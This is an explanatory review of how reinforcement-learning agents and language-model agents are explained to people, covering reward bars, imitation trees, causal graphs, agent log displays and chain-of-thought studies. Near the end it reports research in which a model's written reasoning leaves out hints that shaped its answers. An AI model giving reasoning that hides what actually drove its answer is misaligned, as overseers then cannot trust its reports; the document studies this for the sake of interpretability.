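Suppose that pressing the accelerator slightly harder raises the forecast for progress at a rate of 3, and lowers the forecasts for collisions and fuel at rates of 2 and 1. Progress then accounts for 50% of the total influence, collisions for 33% and fuel for 17%. The user sees these three percentages, however many pedal positions there are.

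MacGlashan and colleagues plotted these percentages over one run of the simulated two-legged robot. The reward for moving forward dominated except at two points, where the penalty for falling did. The first came when the robot was in danger of falling into a pit, and lasted until the robot steadied itself. The second came later, when it got stuck at an obstacle. They concluded that this agent preferred standing to falling when it couldn't move forward, and that it might need more exploration to learn to get past the obstacle.

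The measure can be uninformative when the agent has already found the best action. In the accelerator example, the slopes cancel out (3 − 2 − 1 = 0) at the best pedal position. With only two reward types, the slopes there would have to be equal and opposite, so each type would have an influence of 50% in every such state, unless the pedal was at the end of its range. The slopes also describe only small adjustments, so they can show why the car didn't steer slightly further left, but not why it passed the obstacle on the left rather than the right.

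MacGlashan and colleagues show that developers can compute and use a reward breakdown for continuous actions. Their study had no participants, so it doesn't show whether other people could understand the percentages.

### More reward types

Adding reward types lengthens even a comparison of two actions. The minimal sufficient explanation can shorten it, but only when a few large reasons are enough to determine the decision. The two invented decisions below each have 20 reward types.

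| | One large reason | Many small reasons |
|---|---|---|
| Advantages | One of 12 and nine of 1 | Ten of 1 |
| Disadvantages | Ten of 0.95 | Ten of 0.95 |
| Bars in the short explanation | 2 | 20 |

In both decisions the disadvantages add up to 9.5. A single advantage of 12 outweighs them, and one disadvantage is enough to show why that advantage is necessary. With ten equal advantages, any nine add up to only 9, so the explanation needs all ten. It also needs all ten disadvantages, because nine of them add up to 8.55, less than the 9 from nine advantages. Juozapaitis and colleagues acknowledge that their method does not shorten the explanation when every reason is needed. This is most likely in close decisions, which are often the ones a user finds puzzling.

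The designer can merge reward types to get fewer bars. Merging the fuel penalties for two engines probably does no harm. But if progress favours an action by 9 and collisions count against it by 5, a merged "driving" bar would show +4 and hide the collision risk.

Some training methods add their own type of reward. The actor-critic method that MacGlashan and colleagues extended gives the agent a bonus for varying its actions, which stops it from settling on one course too early. They forecast this bonus as a separate component. Most users would need help to understand a bar for this bonus in a chart, but omitting it would leave out part of the total that the actor learns to maximize.

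### Longer futures

The discount factor determines how much of a bar comes from later rewards. It was 0.9 in the strategy game, so if a reward arrives steadily, about 65% of its bar comes from the first ten moves. Juozapaitis and colleagues used 0.99 for the lander, which reduces that share to about 10%. Ten moves take the lander a fifth of a second, so most of such a bar comes from rewards after that.

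The bar is also an average over everything that might happen. If each move has two possible outcomes, 20 moves can play out in over a million ways. A crash bar of −1 could mean a 1% chance of losing 100 points or a certain loss of 1. Splitting the forecast by time step shows when the agent expects the loss, but each step's value is still an average.

The bars don't show the agent's plan either. For example, a robot in the middle of a warehouse might have to collect parcels from both ends, with a forklift near the left end. The bars for moving right show a small collision penalty. The user can't tell whether the robot is going to collect the parcel on the right or stepping aside before driving past the forklift.

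Hierarchical reinforcement learning can make the plan visible. A high-level policy chooses a subtask, such as fetching the parcel on the right, and a low-level policy chooses the movements. Saulières lists 20 works on hierarchical policies, including one by Rietz and colleagues that combines them with reward decomposition to explain both the overall policy and single actions. In the warehouse, the display could show the current goal next to the bars. The low-level forecasts would need to look only as far ahead as the end of the trip to that goal, and the high-level policy would choose among a few goals instead of every possible movement.

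It also requires the designer to choose the goals and reward the low-level policy for reaching them. An agent trained without goals must be retrained before it can be explained this way. The low-level bars explain only how the agent pursues a goal, so the user needs a second chart to see why the agent chose it. No experiment seems to have tested whether seeing the goal helps people read reward bars correctly.

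### Rewards and agents that don't split

Some rewards have no meaningful parts. If a chess program gets 1 for a win and −1 for a loss, its reward chart has a single "result" bar for each move, which is the Q-value. The designer could add points for capturing pieces, but the program would learn to pursue something other than winning. A reward can also combine its parts by multiplying them, for example speed times passenger comfort. Neither factor produces a reward on its own, so there are no separate amounts to add up.

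The training method can also be an obstacle. In PPO and A2C, two widely used methods, the critic usually makes one forecast of the reward from the current state, rather than one for each action. MacGlashan and colleagues note that a designer can split this forecast too. The resulting chart would have one group of bars for the whole situation, so a user could see that a crash was likely but couldn't compare braking with swerving. With a simulator, a developer could try each action and chart the situation that follows. But the agent didn't make that comparison when it chose, so the chart might not faithfully explain its decision.

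### Copying the agent into a simpler model

For agents like these, a developer can train a simpler model to imitate the agent's choices and then explain the imitation. Saulières counts 34 works that do this for a whole policy, half of them with decision trees. Qian, Guo and Zhao (2026), in *ReShap*, applied the idea to agents that play from images. Their program works as follows:

1. The trained agent plays 1,000 games while the program records each situation and the action the agent took.
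2. A neural network condenses the images, four frames of 84 × 84 pixels, into 16 numbers called features.
3. A method called SHAP estimates how much each feature contributed to the agent's choice.
4. The program trains a decision tree or a regression formula to predict the action from the features.

The method was tested on *Ms. Pac-Man* (9 actions), the racing game *RoadRunner* (18 actions) and *Lunar Lander* (4 actions). The trees played the two Atari games about as well as the original agents, reaching 98.9% and 102.7% of their scores in *RoadRunner*. Two of the Atari results mean little, because the A2C agents took the same action throughout both games and any model can copy that.

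Linear regression scored almost nothing in *RoadRunner*. It treats action numbers as quantities and rounds its prediction to the nearest one, so a situation between those that call for actions 2 and 8 may produce action 5, which could be unrelated to either.

A good score doesn't prove that a copy makes the same decisions. The clearest example is the *Lunar Lander* agent trained with DQN.

| Copy | Same action as the agent | Score compared with the agent |
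|---|---|---|
| Decision tree | 78.0% | 45.6% |
| Logistic regression | 73.0% | 198.4% |

The tree matched the agent more often but scored less than half as much. The logistic regression scored almost twice as much as the agent it was supposed to explain, so it must have behaved differently in decisions that affected the score. Qian and colleagues treat the score as their main measure and agreement as a secondary one, which makes sense if the goal is to replace the agent with a simpler model. Someone who wants to understand the agent should care more about agreement, and about which decisions the copy gets wrong.

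The trees are also less readable than they first appear. In one *Ms. Pac-Man* example, the path checks that feature 13 is above 0.81, then that feature 7 is at most 1.97 and feature 11 at most 20.08, and ends at action 7. A person can follow every step and still not know what feature 13 represents, or whether it relates to the ghosts. Qian and colleagues acknowledge this loss of meaning. In *Lunar Lander* the features are physical quantities, so a path that checks the rocket's vertical speed and rotation before firing the main engine makes sense. However, the published trees show only the top few levels, while the scores and agreement figures come from the full trees, so those figures don't measure how closely the readable version matches the agent.

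Qian and colleagues gave 50 people four questions about a *Ms. Pac-Man* tree. For each question, participants saw a situation and had to work out which action the tree would choose. This tests whether people can follow a tree, and someone could answer every question correctly even if the tree were wrong about the agent. The study did not compare the tree with another display. Its materials also seem inconsistent, because the listed questions give values for features 2, 4 and 12 but the published tree checks feature 13 first.

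### Explaining strategy instead of single actions

*CausalXRL* (Zhang, Papenhausen and Mueller, 2026) explains a large game, *MicroRTS*, at a coarser level. In this strategy game for research, two players gather resources, put up buildings and fight on a map of 16 × 16 cells. Each cell has 27 features, so one state contains 6,912 numbers. *CausalXRL* replaces these with quantities chosen by experts, such as how many workers or barracks each side has.

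Their program then looks for cause and effect among the quantities. For each pair, it trains a statistical model on recorded games to predict how one quantity will change, given the other and all the rest. It compares the predictions for a high and a low value of the possible cause. If the middle 95% of the estimated effects are all above zero or all below it, the program draws an arrow. An arrow from the agent's barracks to its light units, for example, means that more barracks lead to more light units. One graph covers all the recorded games, and a local graph shows the strength of each arrow in a particular situation.

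A graph of 14 variables has 182 possible arrows, and the program built it in about half a second, while two older methods took 7.4 and 20.9 seconds. With 200 variables, the number of possible arrows would rise to 39,800, and Zhang and colleagues say that analysing and drawing hundreds of variables is still difficult.

In a smaller version of the game, the local models predicted the agent's action correctly 86.0% of the time, compared with 80.3% for a decision tree. The test included only situations where the graph had an arrow leading to the action, so the result doesn't cover situations where the graph can't explain the action.

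The arrows represent real causes only if the chosen quantities include everything relevant. Unit counts leave out positions, so a heavy unit beside the enemy's base counts the same as one on the far side of the map. If positions affect both what the agent builds and what it loses, an arrow could be misleading. Zhang and colleagues present the graphs as models of the agent's behaviour, not of its internal reasoning. Unlike reward bars, the graphs don't show what the agent expected to gain.

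Some arrows are also less certain than others. In one situation, the local graph had negative arrows in both directions between the agent's heavy units and its ranged units, which attack from a distance. Zhang and colleagues interpreted this as a trade-off between building the two types. In the graph for all games, the same two arrows disappeared when the researchers raised the required range from 95% to 99%. One expert in their user study found the pair of arrows confusing until the experimenter explained it.

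That study had eight participants, each with more than seven years' experience of strategy games. They answered multiple-choice questions about what would happen next, some with a local graph and some without. Without the graph, they could look back at earlier moments and see SHAP values. All eight answers with the graph were correct, compared with four of eight without it.

This is promising but could be luck. If each person gave one answer with the graph and one without, four people were right only with the graph and nobody was right only without it. Even if the graph made no difference, a four-to-zero split in either direction would occur one time in eight. Zhang and colleagues call the evidence exploratory.

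The questions also suited the graph. One was which type of the agent's units would be affected first if the enemy built more heavy units, and an arrow from the enemy's heavy units to one of those types nearly gives the answer. Another was what the agent would build to counter the enemy's heavy units, which is a harder test of whether people understand its strategy. Neither question required participants to predict where a unit would move or whom it would attack.

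### Computing an explanation and understanding an agent

Researchers can now compute explanations for much larger tasks than those in which they have shown that people understand the agent.

| Explanation | Task | What people did |
|---|---|---|
| Reward bars (Anderson and colleagues) | 4 actions, 6 reward types | 124 people described the agent and predicted its moves |
| Influence (MacGlashan and colleagues) | Continuous actions in simulated control tasks | – |
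| Imitation by a tree (Qian and colleagues) | Image input, up to 18 actions | 50 people worked out what a tree would do |
| Causal graph (Zhang and colleagues) | *MicroRTS*, with 6,912 numbers per state | 8 experts answered questions about strategy |

The methods for larger tasks all explain something smaller than the agent's full decision, such as a slight adjustment, an imitation or a set of unit counts. People may understand that explanation perfectly and still be wrong about the agent. Experimenters can check for this by asking participants what the original agent would do in situations they haven't seen, as Anderson and colleagues did.

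Experimenters would also need to vary the size of the task while keeping the same kind of display, for example by giving the agent one unit to command, then two, then eight. The strategy game and *MicroRTS* differ in their displays, questions and participants as well as in size, so comparing the two results can't show how many actions or reward types people can cope with.

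## Displays for language-model agents

A language-model agent uses a large language model to choose its actions. It acts by writing text, which can include commands to software tools such as a search engine. Most of these agents have no reward forecasts to chart. Even with forecasts, the reward bars would be hard to select and read, because a language-model agent faces far more states and actions than the agents in the games above.

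### Why there are no forecasts to show

*Legibility is Not Interpretability* (Du, Hoyle and colleagues, 2026) describes a language model in the same terms as other reward-trained agents. The state is the user's request plus everything the model has written so far. The action is the next step of its reasoning, such as a paragraph. Almost every state is therefore new, and there are too many possible next paragraphs to draw a group of bars for each.

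A language model calculates a probability for every word or piece of a word that could come next. These probabilities show what the model is likely to write, but they are not amounts of reward and don't divide into reward types.

A program or another model usually calculates the reward only during training, by scoring the agent's work, and not when the finished agent works for a user.

Some training methods don't need forecasts even during training. Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a common one, works like this:

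1. The model attempts the same task several times.
2. Each attempt receives a single reward.
3. The program subtracts the group's average reward from the attempt's own reward. The result is the attempt's advantage.
4. If the advantage is positive, training makes all the text in that attempt more likely. If it is negative, training makes the text less likely.

Because GRPO only compares finished attempts, it leaves behind no Q-values that a designer could split into bars.

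### Splitting the training reward

The training reward can still be divided. *Reinforcement Learning with Decomposed Subtasks* (Terzolo, Sinha and colleagues, 2026) describes two attempts at a task in ScienceWorld, a text-based science simulator, that both earn a reward of 0.4. In one, the agent fails to collect everything it needs for an experiment. In the other, it collects the right items but misinterprets the results. GRPO gives both attempts the same advantage, so it treats the correct collecting and the misinterpretation in the second attempt the same way.

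Their method, RLDS, uses a fixed list of subtasks for each kind of task. After an attempt, the model grades its own work on each subtask from 1 (failure) to 5. Each subtask then receives a share of the reward:

share = reward × (grade − 1) / sum of (grade − 1) over all subtasks

With two subtasks and some invented grades, the attempts might look like this.

| | Collecting: grade | Interpreting: grade | Collecting: share | Interpreting: share |
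|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attempt 1 | 2 | 4 | 0.1 | 0.3 |
| Attempt 2 | 4 | 2 | 0.3 | 0.1 |

The average share is 0.2 for each subtask, so attempt 2 has an advantage of +0.1 for collecting and −0.1 for interpreting. If these were the only two attempts, GRPO would give both an advantage of 0 and learn nothing from them. In RLDS, the model identifies the turn that decided each subtask, and the program concentrates credit around that turn. Training therefore makes the text around the successful collection more likely and the text around the misinterpretation less likely.

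Terzolo and colleagues trained a small model on four kinds of task. Compared with plain GRPO, RLDS raised the best test score by 11.5 points in ScienceWorld and by 9.8 in FrozenLake, a grid game with hidden dangers. On two research and question-answering tasks, the differences were no larger than the noise. RLDS also lets the model retry some failed attempts, which plain GRPO doesn't, so the gains may not come entirely from the split.

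The split can help a developer understand training. The records for ScienceWorld suggested that, after about 200 training steps, the model had learned to handle the simulator and that scientific reasoning had become the more important skill. Such records are similar to a separate learning curve for each reward type.

The shares explain much less about a particular choice. They divide the reward for a finished attempt, so an action the agent rejected has no share, whereas reward bars predict what will follow from each available action. The trained agent also doesn't use the shares when it acts.

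The shares also depend on how the model grades its own work. The *Lunar Lander* simulator records how much fuel the rocket burns, whereas RLDS uses the model's grades to set how much of the reward is credited to "scientific reasoning". The formula makes the shares add up to the reward, so checking the total can't reveal a bad grade. If an attempt earns 0, every share is 0, whatever the grades.

### What builders want to see

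Without reward bars, users have to rely on other records of the agent's work. *So There's a Catch-22 Here* (Naik, Passi and colleagues, 2026) reports interviews with 13 people at a large technology company about what transparency should mean for systems in which several language-model agents work together. All 13 had built such a system, and eight had technical jobs.

Participants wanted different information for different readers. Developers needed to see the messages between agents and what each agent knew when it made a decision, so they could find faults. Several participants preferred to give ordinary users a simpler account of what the system can and can't do. Others wanted records that would let an organization check how an agent had used sensitive data.

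One participant wanted a log showing what information the agents had fetched, which tools they had picked, and why. A log can easily record the search and the tool, but it contains a reason only if the model wrote one, and that reason may not be what determined the choice.

The "catch-22" in the title comes from a participant who thought transparency was essential for long-term trust, but that customers first had to be convinced the system worked at all. Another said that developers usually start thinking about transparency when something goes wrong. If they wait that long to add a log, they will have no record of the first failure.

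The interviews gathered the views of a few early builders at one company and didn't test whether any display helps people understand an agent.

### Finding facts in a log

In *AgentGUI*, Zhao, Sohn and colleagues (2026) tested whether a better layout helps people find information in an agent's log. AgentGUI visually separates the agent's reasoning, tool use and results, and shows how long the agent spent on each activity. Eight participants used it for one log and an existing dashboard for another. Both displays covered the same categories of information.

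For each log, participants answered 14 or 15 questions about what the agent had done, how long it had taken, which files it had produced, which commands it had run and what had gone wrong. They took an average of 90 seconds per question with AgentGUI and 145 seconds with the dashboard (p = 0.023). They answered 93% of the questions correctly with AgentGUI and 80% with the dashboard (p = 0.031). Without one score of 50%, the dashboard's average would have been about 84%.

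The time saved is useful to anyone who supervises agents. But the answers were in the log, and participants received guidance on where to look, so someone could answer every question correctly without knowing why the agent chose one approach over another.

*Atlas* (Suh, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) presents a tool of the same name for scientists who use research agents. The tool also shows options the agent didn't take. It draws the agent's work as a tree with the research goal at its root. The branches show the directions the agent pursued, postponed or ruled out, and a user can open a branch to read the recorded reason.

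Fourteen researchers each submitted two research questions, and an agent worked on each question for an average of 84 minutes. A typical run contained about 170 papers, hypotheses, experiments and other items, along with 22 postponed options and 6 that the agent had ruled out. Each researcher reviewed one run in Atlas and the other in a standard workspace with a chat window and a document viewer, spending about 20 minutes on each.

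Participants rated how well they could see what the agent had decided and why. The median rating was 6.0 for Atlas and 3.8 for the standard workspace (p = 0.0002). The standard workspace also contained the pursued, postponed and rejected paths, but people had to find them in a long narrative. Participants reported a lower workload with Atlas (median 8.8 out of 20, compared with 12.0).

So arranging the same information differently can matter a great deal. However, Suh and colleagues measured people's opinions of the displays, and they acknowledge that these opinions don't show whether people checked the agent's work more accurately.

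Six of the participants later used Atlas for their own research for about a week. One had concluded from the agent's summary that an experiment had run successfully, then saw in the tree that the agent had failed to retrieve the intended dataset. The tree was less helpful for understanding the agent's reasons. Two people who looked for the thinking behind a branch found only the sequence of steps. Even where the tree gives a reason, a language model wrote it, so a user can't assume that it is faithful.

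People can approve of an agent's decision and still not understand how the agent reached it. *SpotMe*, the assistant studied in *Controlling Proactive Multimodal AI* (2026), decides for itself when to offer help and can show users when it chose to stay silent. All 16 participants found this display helpful for understanding how the assistant made decisions, rating it 6.44 out of 7 on average. One agreed that the assistant had been right to stay silent, but couldn't tell how it had inferred that no help was needed.

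### Showing decisions the user didn't ask for

A request rarely settles every detail, so an agent has to make some decisions. *Agentic Path Maps* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Reif and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a teacher who asks an agent for the price of aquarium tickets for a class. The agent assumes all the children live in the state, and the teacher has to pay a surcharge on arrival. A log that accurately reports the website's resident price might not alert the teacher to this assumption.

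The researchers, at the University of Washington, tested whether it helps to show people what would have happened under other assumptions. They recruited 48 people with some knowledge of statistics and gave each two questions about data, such as whether having children affects the rate of extramarital affairs. Each dataset had nine defensible analyses, which differed in choices such as the statistical model and gave results ranging from negative to positive. Participants saw a single analysis for one question and either three or all nine for the other.

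Participants gave an estimate before and after seeing the results. The experimenters calculated how far each person had moved towards an extreme result:

weight = (final estimate − first estimate) / (displayed result − first estimate)

Someone who starts at 0, sees a result of 10 and ends at 6 has put a weight of 0.6 on that result. When people saw several analyses, their weight on extreme results was 0.28 lower on average. Their final estimates were also closer to the median of the nine results.

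People spent about 138 seconds longer reviewing several analyses than reviewing one. On a nine-point scale, they rated the task 0.67 points more complex and the presentation 0.41 points more demanding. Seeing nine analyses had little clear benefit over seeing three, so a designer may be able to limit the extra time and effort by showing only a few.

Few people would have thought of the alternatives themselves. When the experimenters asked what they would try next, only six of the 48 named a specific different model or variable to include.

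The size of the benefit depends partly on the comparison, because the single analysis was always the one with the highest or lowest result. Relying on it was bound to pull people away from the median. An agent that chose a typical analysis would have misled them less.

Experts had also worked out the alternatives in advance. An agent that drew its own map might overlook the assumption that matters most, such as where the children live. Like COViz, the map shows what another choice would lead to. It couldn't show the agent's own reasons for choosing an analysis, because the experimenters told the agent which ones to run.

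Pu, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Too Long to Watch, Too Short to Leave*, showed people an agent's decisions while it was still working. Their tool, Sidecar, developed at Google DeepMind and the University of Toronto, adds a second chat beside the main one, with short cards listing decisions the user's request left open. For a website that organizes shared meals, a card might show the formula the agent chose for the number of dishes. Other cards contain ideas to explore.

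Sixteen participants made short videos or simple web tools, once with Sidecar and once without it. They rated both experiences from 1 to 7.

| Median rating | With Sidecar | Without |
|---|---|---|
| Made progress while the agent worked | 5.0 | 2.0 |
| Felt involved in what the agent was doing | 5.0 | 3.5 |
| Considered alternatives they wouldn't have thought of | 6.0 | 4.0 |
| Mental demand | 5.0 | 2.5 |

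Median waits for the agent were similar, at 72 seconds with Sidecar and 76 without. But people spent only 13% of that time away from the agent's page with Sidecar, compared with 35% without it. Sidecar's main drawback was therefore that it took up attention people would otherwise have given to email, other work or shopping.

Six participants noticed an unwanted decision early enough to step in while the agent was still working. The cards were less useful when they covered decisions the participant did not care about. One designer with no coding background had no interest in the agent's choice of algorithm and wanted to know where it had got the font and spacing.

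Pu and colleagues didn't test the cards separately from the second chat, so it isn't clear how much each contributed. They also didn't measure whether the finished videos and tools were better.

Atlas reduced people's workload, while Sidecar and the path maps increased it. Much of this difference probably arose because Atlas rearranged information that people otherwise had to find in a transcript, whereas the other two displays gave people decisions to consider that they might never have noticed. Some of the extra effort may be unavoidable, because weighing alternatives takes thought.

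### Can readers tell what influenced the model?

Many language models write out their reasoning before they answer. This text looks like a direct explanation of the answer and needs no special display. *Humans Perceive Wrong Narratives from AI Reasoning Texts* (Levy, Elyoseph and Goldberg, 2025) tested how well people understand it by asking 80 people with university degrees to identify which earlier sentence had influenced a later one.

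The researchers used reasoning that two models, DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen-3, wrote about simple maths problems. To test what influenced a later sentence, they removed one earlier sentence at a time, kept the rest, and had the model write the later sentence again. If the later sentence's meaning changed, the removed sentence had influenced it. They turned off random variation in the model's output, so chance couldn't cause the change.

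Each participant answered 50 questions with four options. In each question, only one option had influenced the later sentence. Participants were right 29% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. Even on questions where at least half the participants agreed, the most popular answer was right only about 40% of the time. Education and experience with AI made no difference.

In one example, a man runs 60-metre sprints, and the later sentence is "Each sprint is 60 meters." The correct earlier sentence to pick is "Hmm, let me break this down step by step," though a reader might pick the one that repeats the problem, including the 60 metres. The model could still state the distance after the researchers removed that repetition, perhaps because the original problem also gives it.

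The example also shows a limit of the test. Without the "Hmm" sentence, the model wrote that it should first find something, which may have been just another way to reach the same answer. A reader could fully understand the calculation and still fail to predict that change. The experiment shows that people are bad at tracing how one sentence leads to another, but they weren't asked what had influenced the final answer.

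Other researchers have studied what influences a model's answer without using human readers. They add a hint to a question, such as a claim that a professor favours one option, and check whether a model that follows the hint mentions it. *Lie to Me* (2026) describes an experiment by Cornish and Rogers in which DeepSeek-R1 solved 445 logic puzzles. Its reasoning acknowledged harmful hints 94.6% of the time, but helpful ones less than 2% of the time.

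Searching a model's chain of thought for a hint can also suggest an influence that wasn't there. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) points out that a model may mention a hint only when checking an answer it has already reached.

Long reasoning texts can make people perform worse and leave them unable to judge how well they have done, according to a 2026 study by Fernandes and colleagues that Pu and colleagues cite.

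### Measuring which steps mattered

Du and colleagues estimate Q-values for a language model after it has answered. They cut the reasoning off after a given step, let the model continue from there 50 times, and count how often it reaches the same final answer. Comparing the counts from before and after a step shows how much the step changed the chance of that answer.

In one geometry problem, the model twice wrote that it might have made an error, in sentences that look almost equally important. The first time, this did not change the probability of the answer it finally gave. The second time, it found a wrong sign in the position of a point, and the probability rose from about 52% to 94%.

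Du and colleagues then asked other language models to pick out the steps that mattered. The more capable models did better than a simple baseline but fell far short of what the measurements would allow. Training a model for the task helped considerably when the original answer was wrong, but much less when it was right. Although these judges were not people, their difficulty suggests that the text may not contain enough information for any reader to identify the important steps reliably.

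Some responses may have no decisive step. When the smallest model tested used its longer "thinking" mode, a correct answer was likely from the first step to the last in 61% of its responses. Without that mode, the figure was 24%.

These estimates are the closest thing here to a reward bar, but they cover only one type of reward, reaching that answer. They compare the step the model wrote with the average of what it might have written instead, and the model did not use them when writing that step.

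They also take a lot of computation, since reasoning with 300 steps requires 15,000 continuations. That is feasible for a small model solving maths problems, but an agent that sends emails or changes files would need a safe copy of its environment for every continuation.
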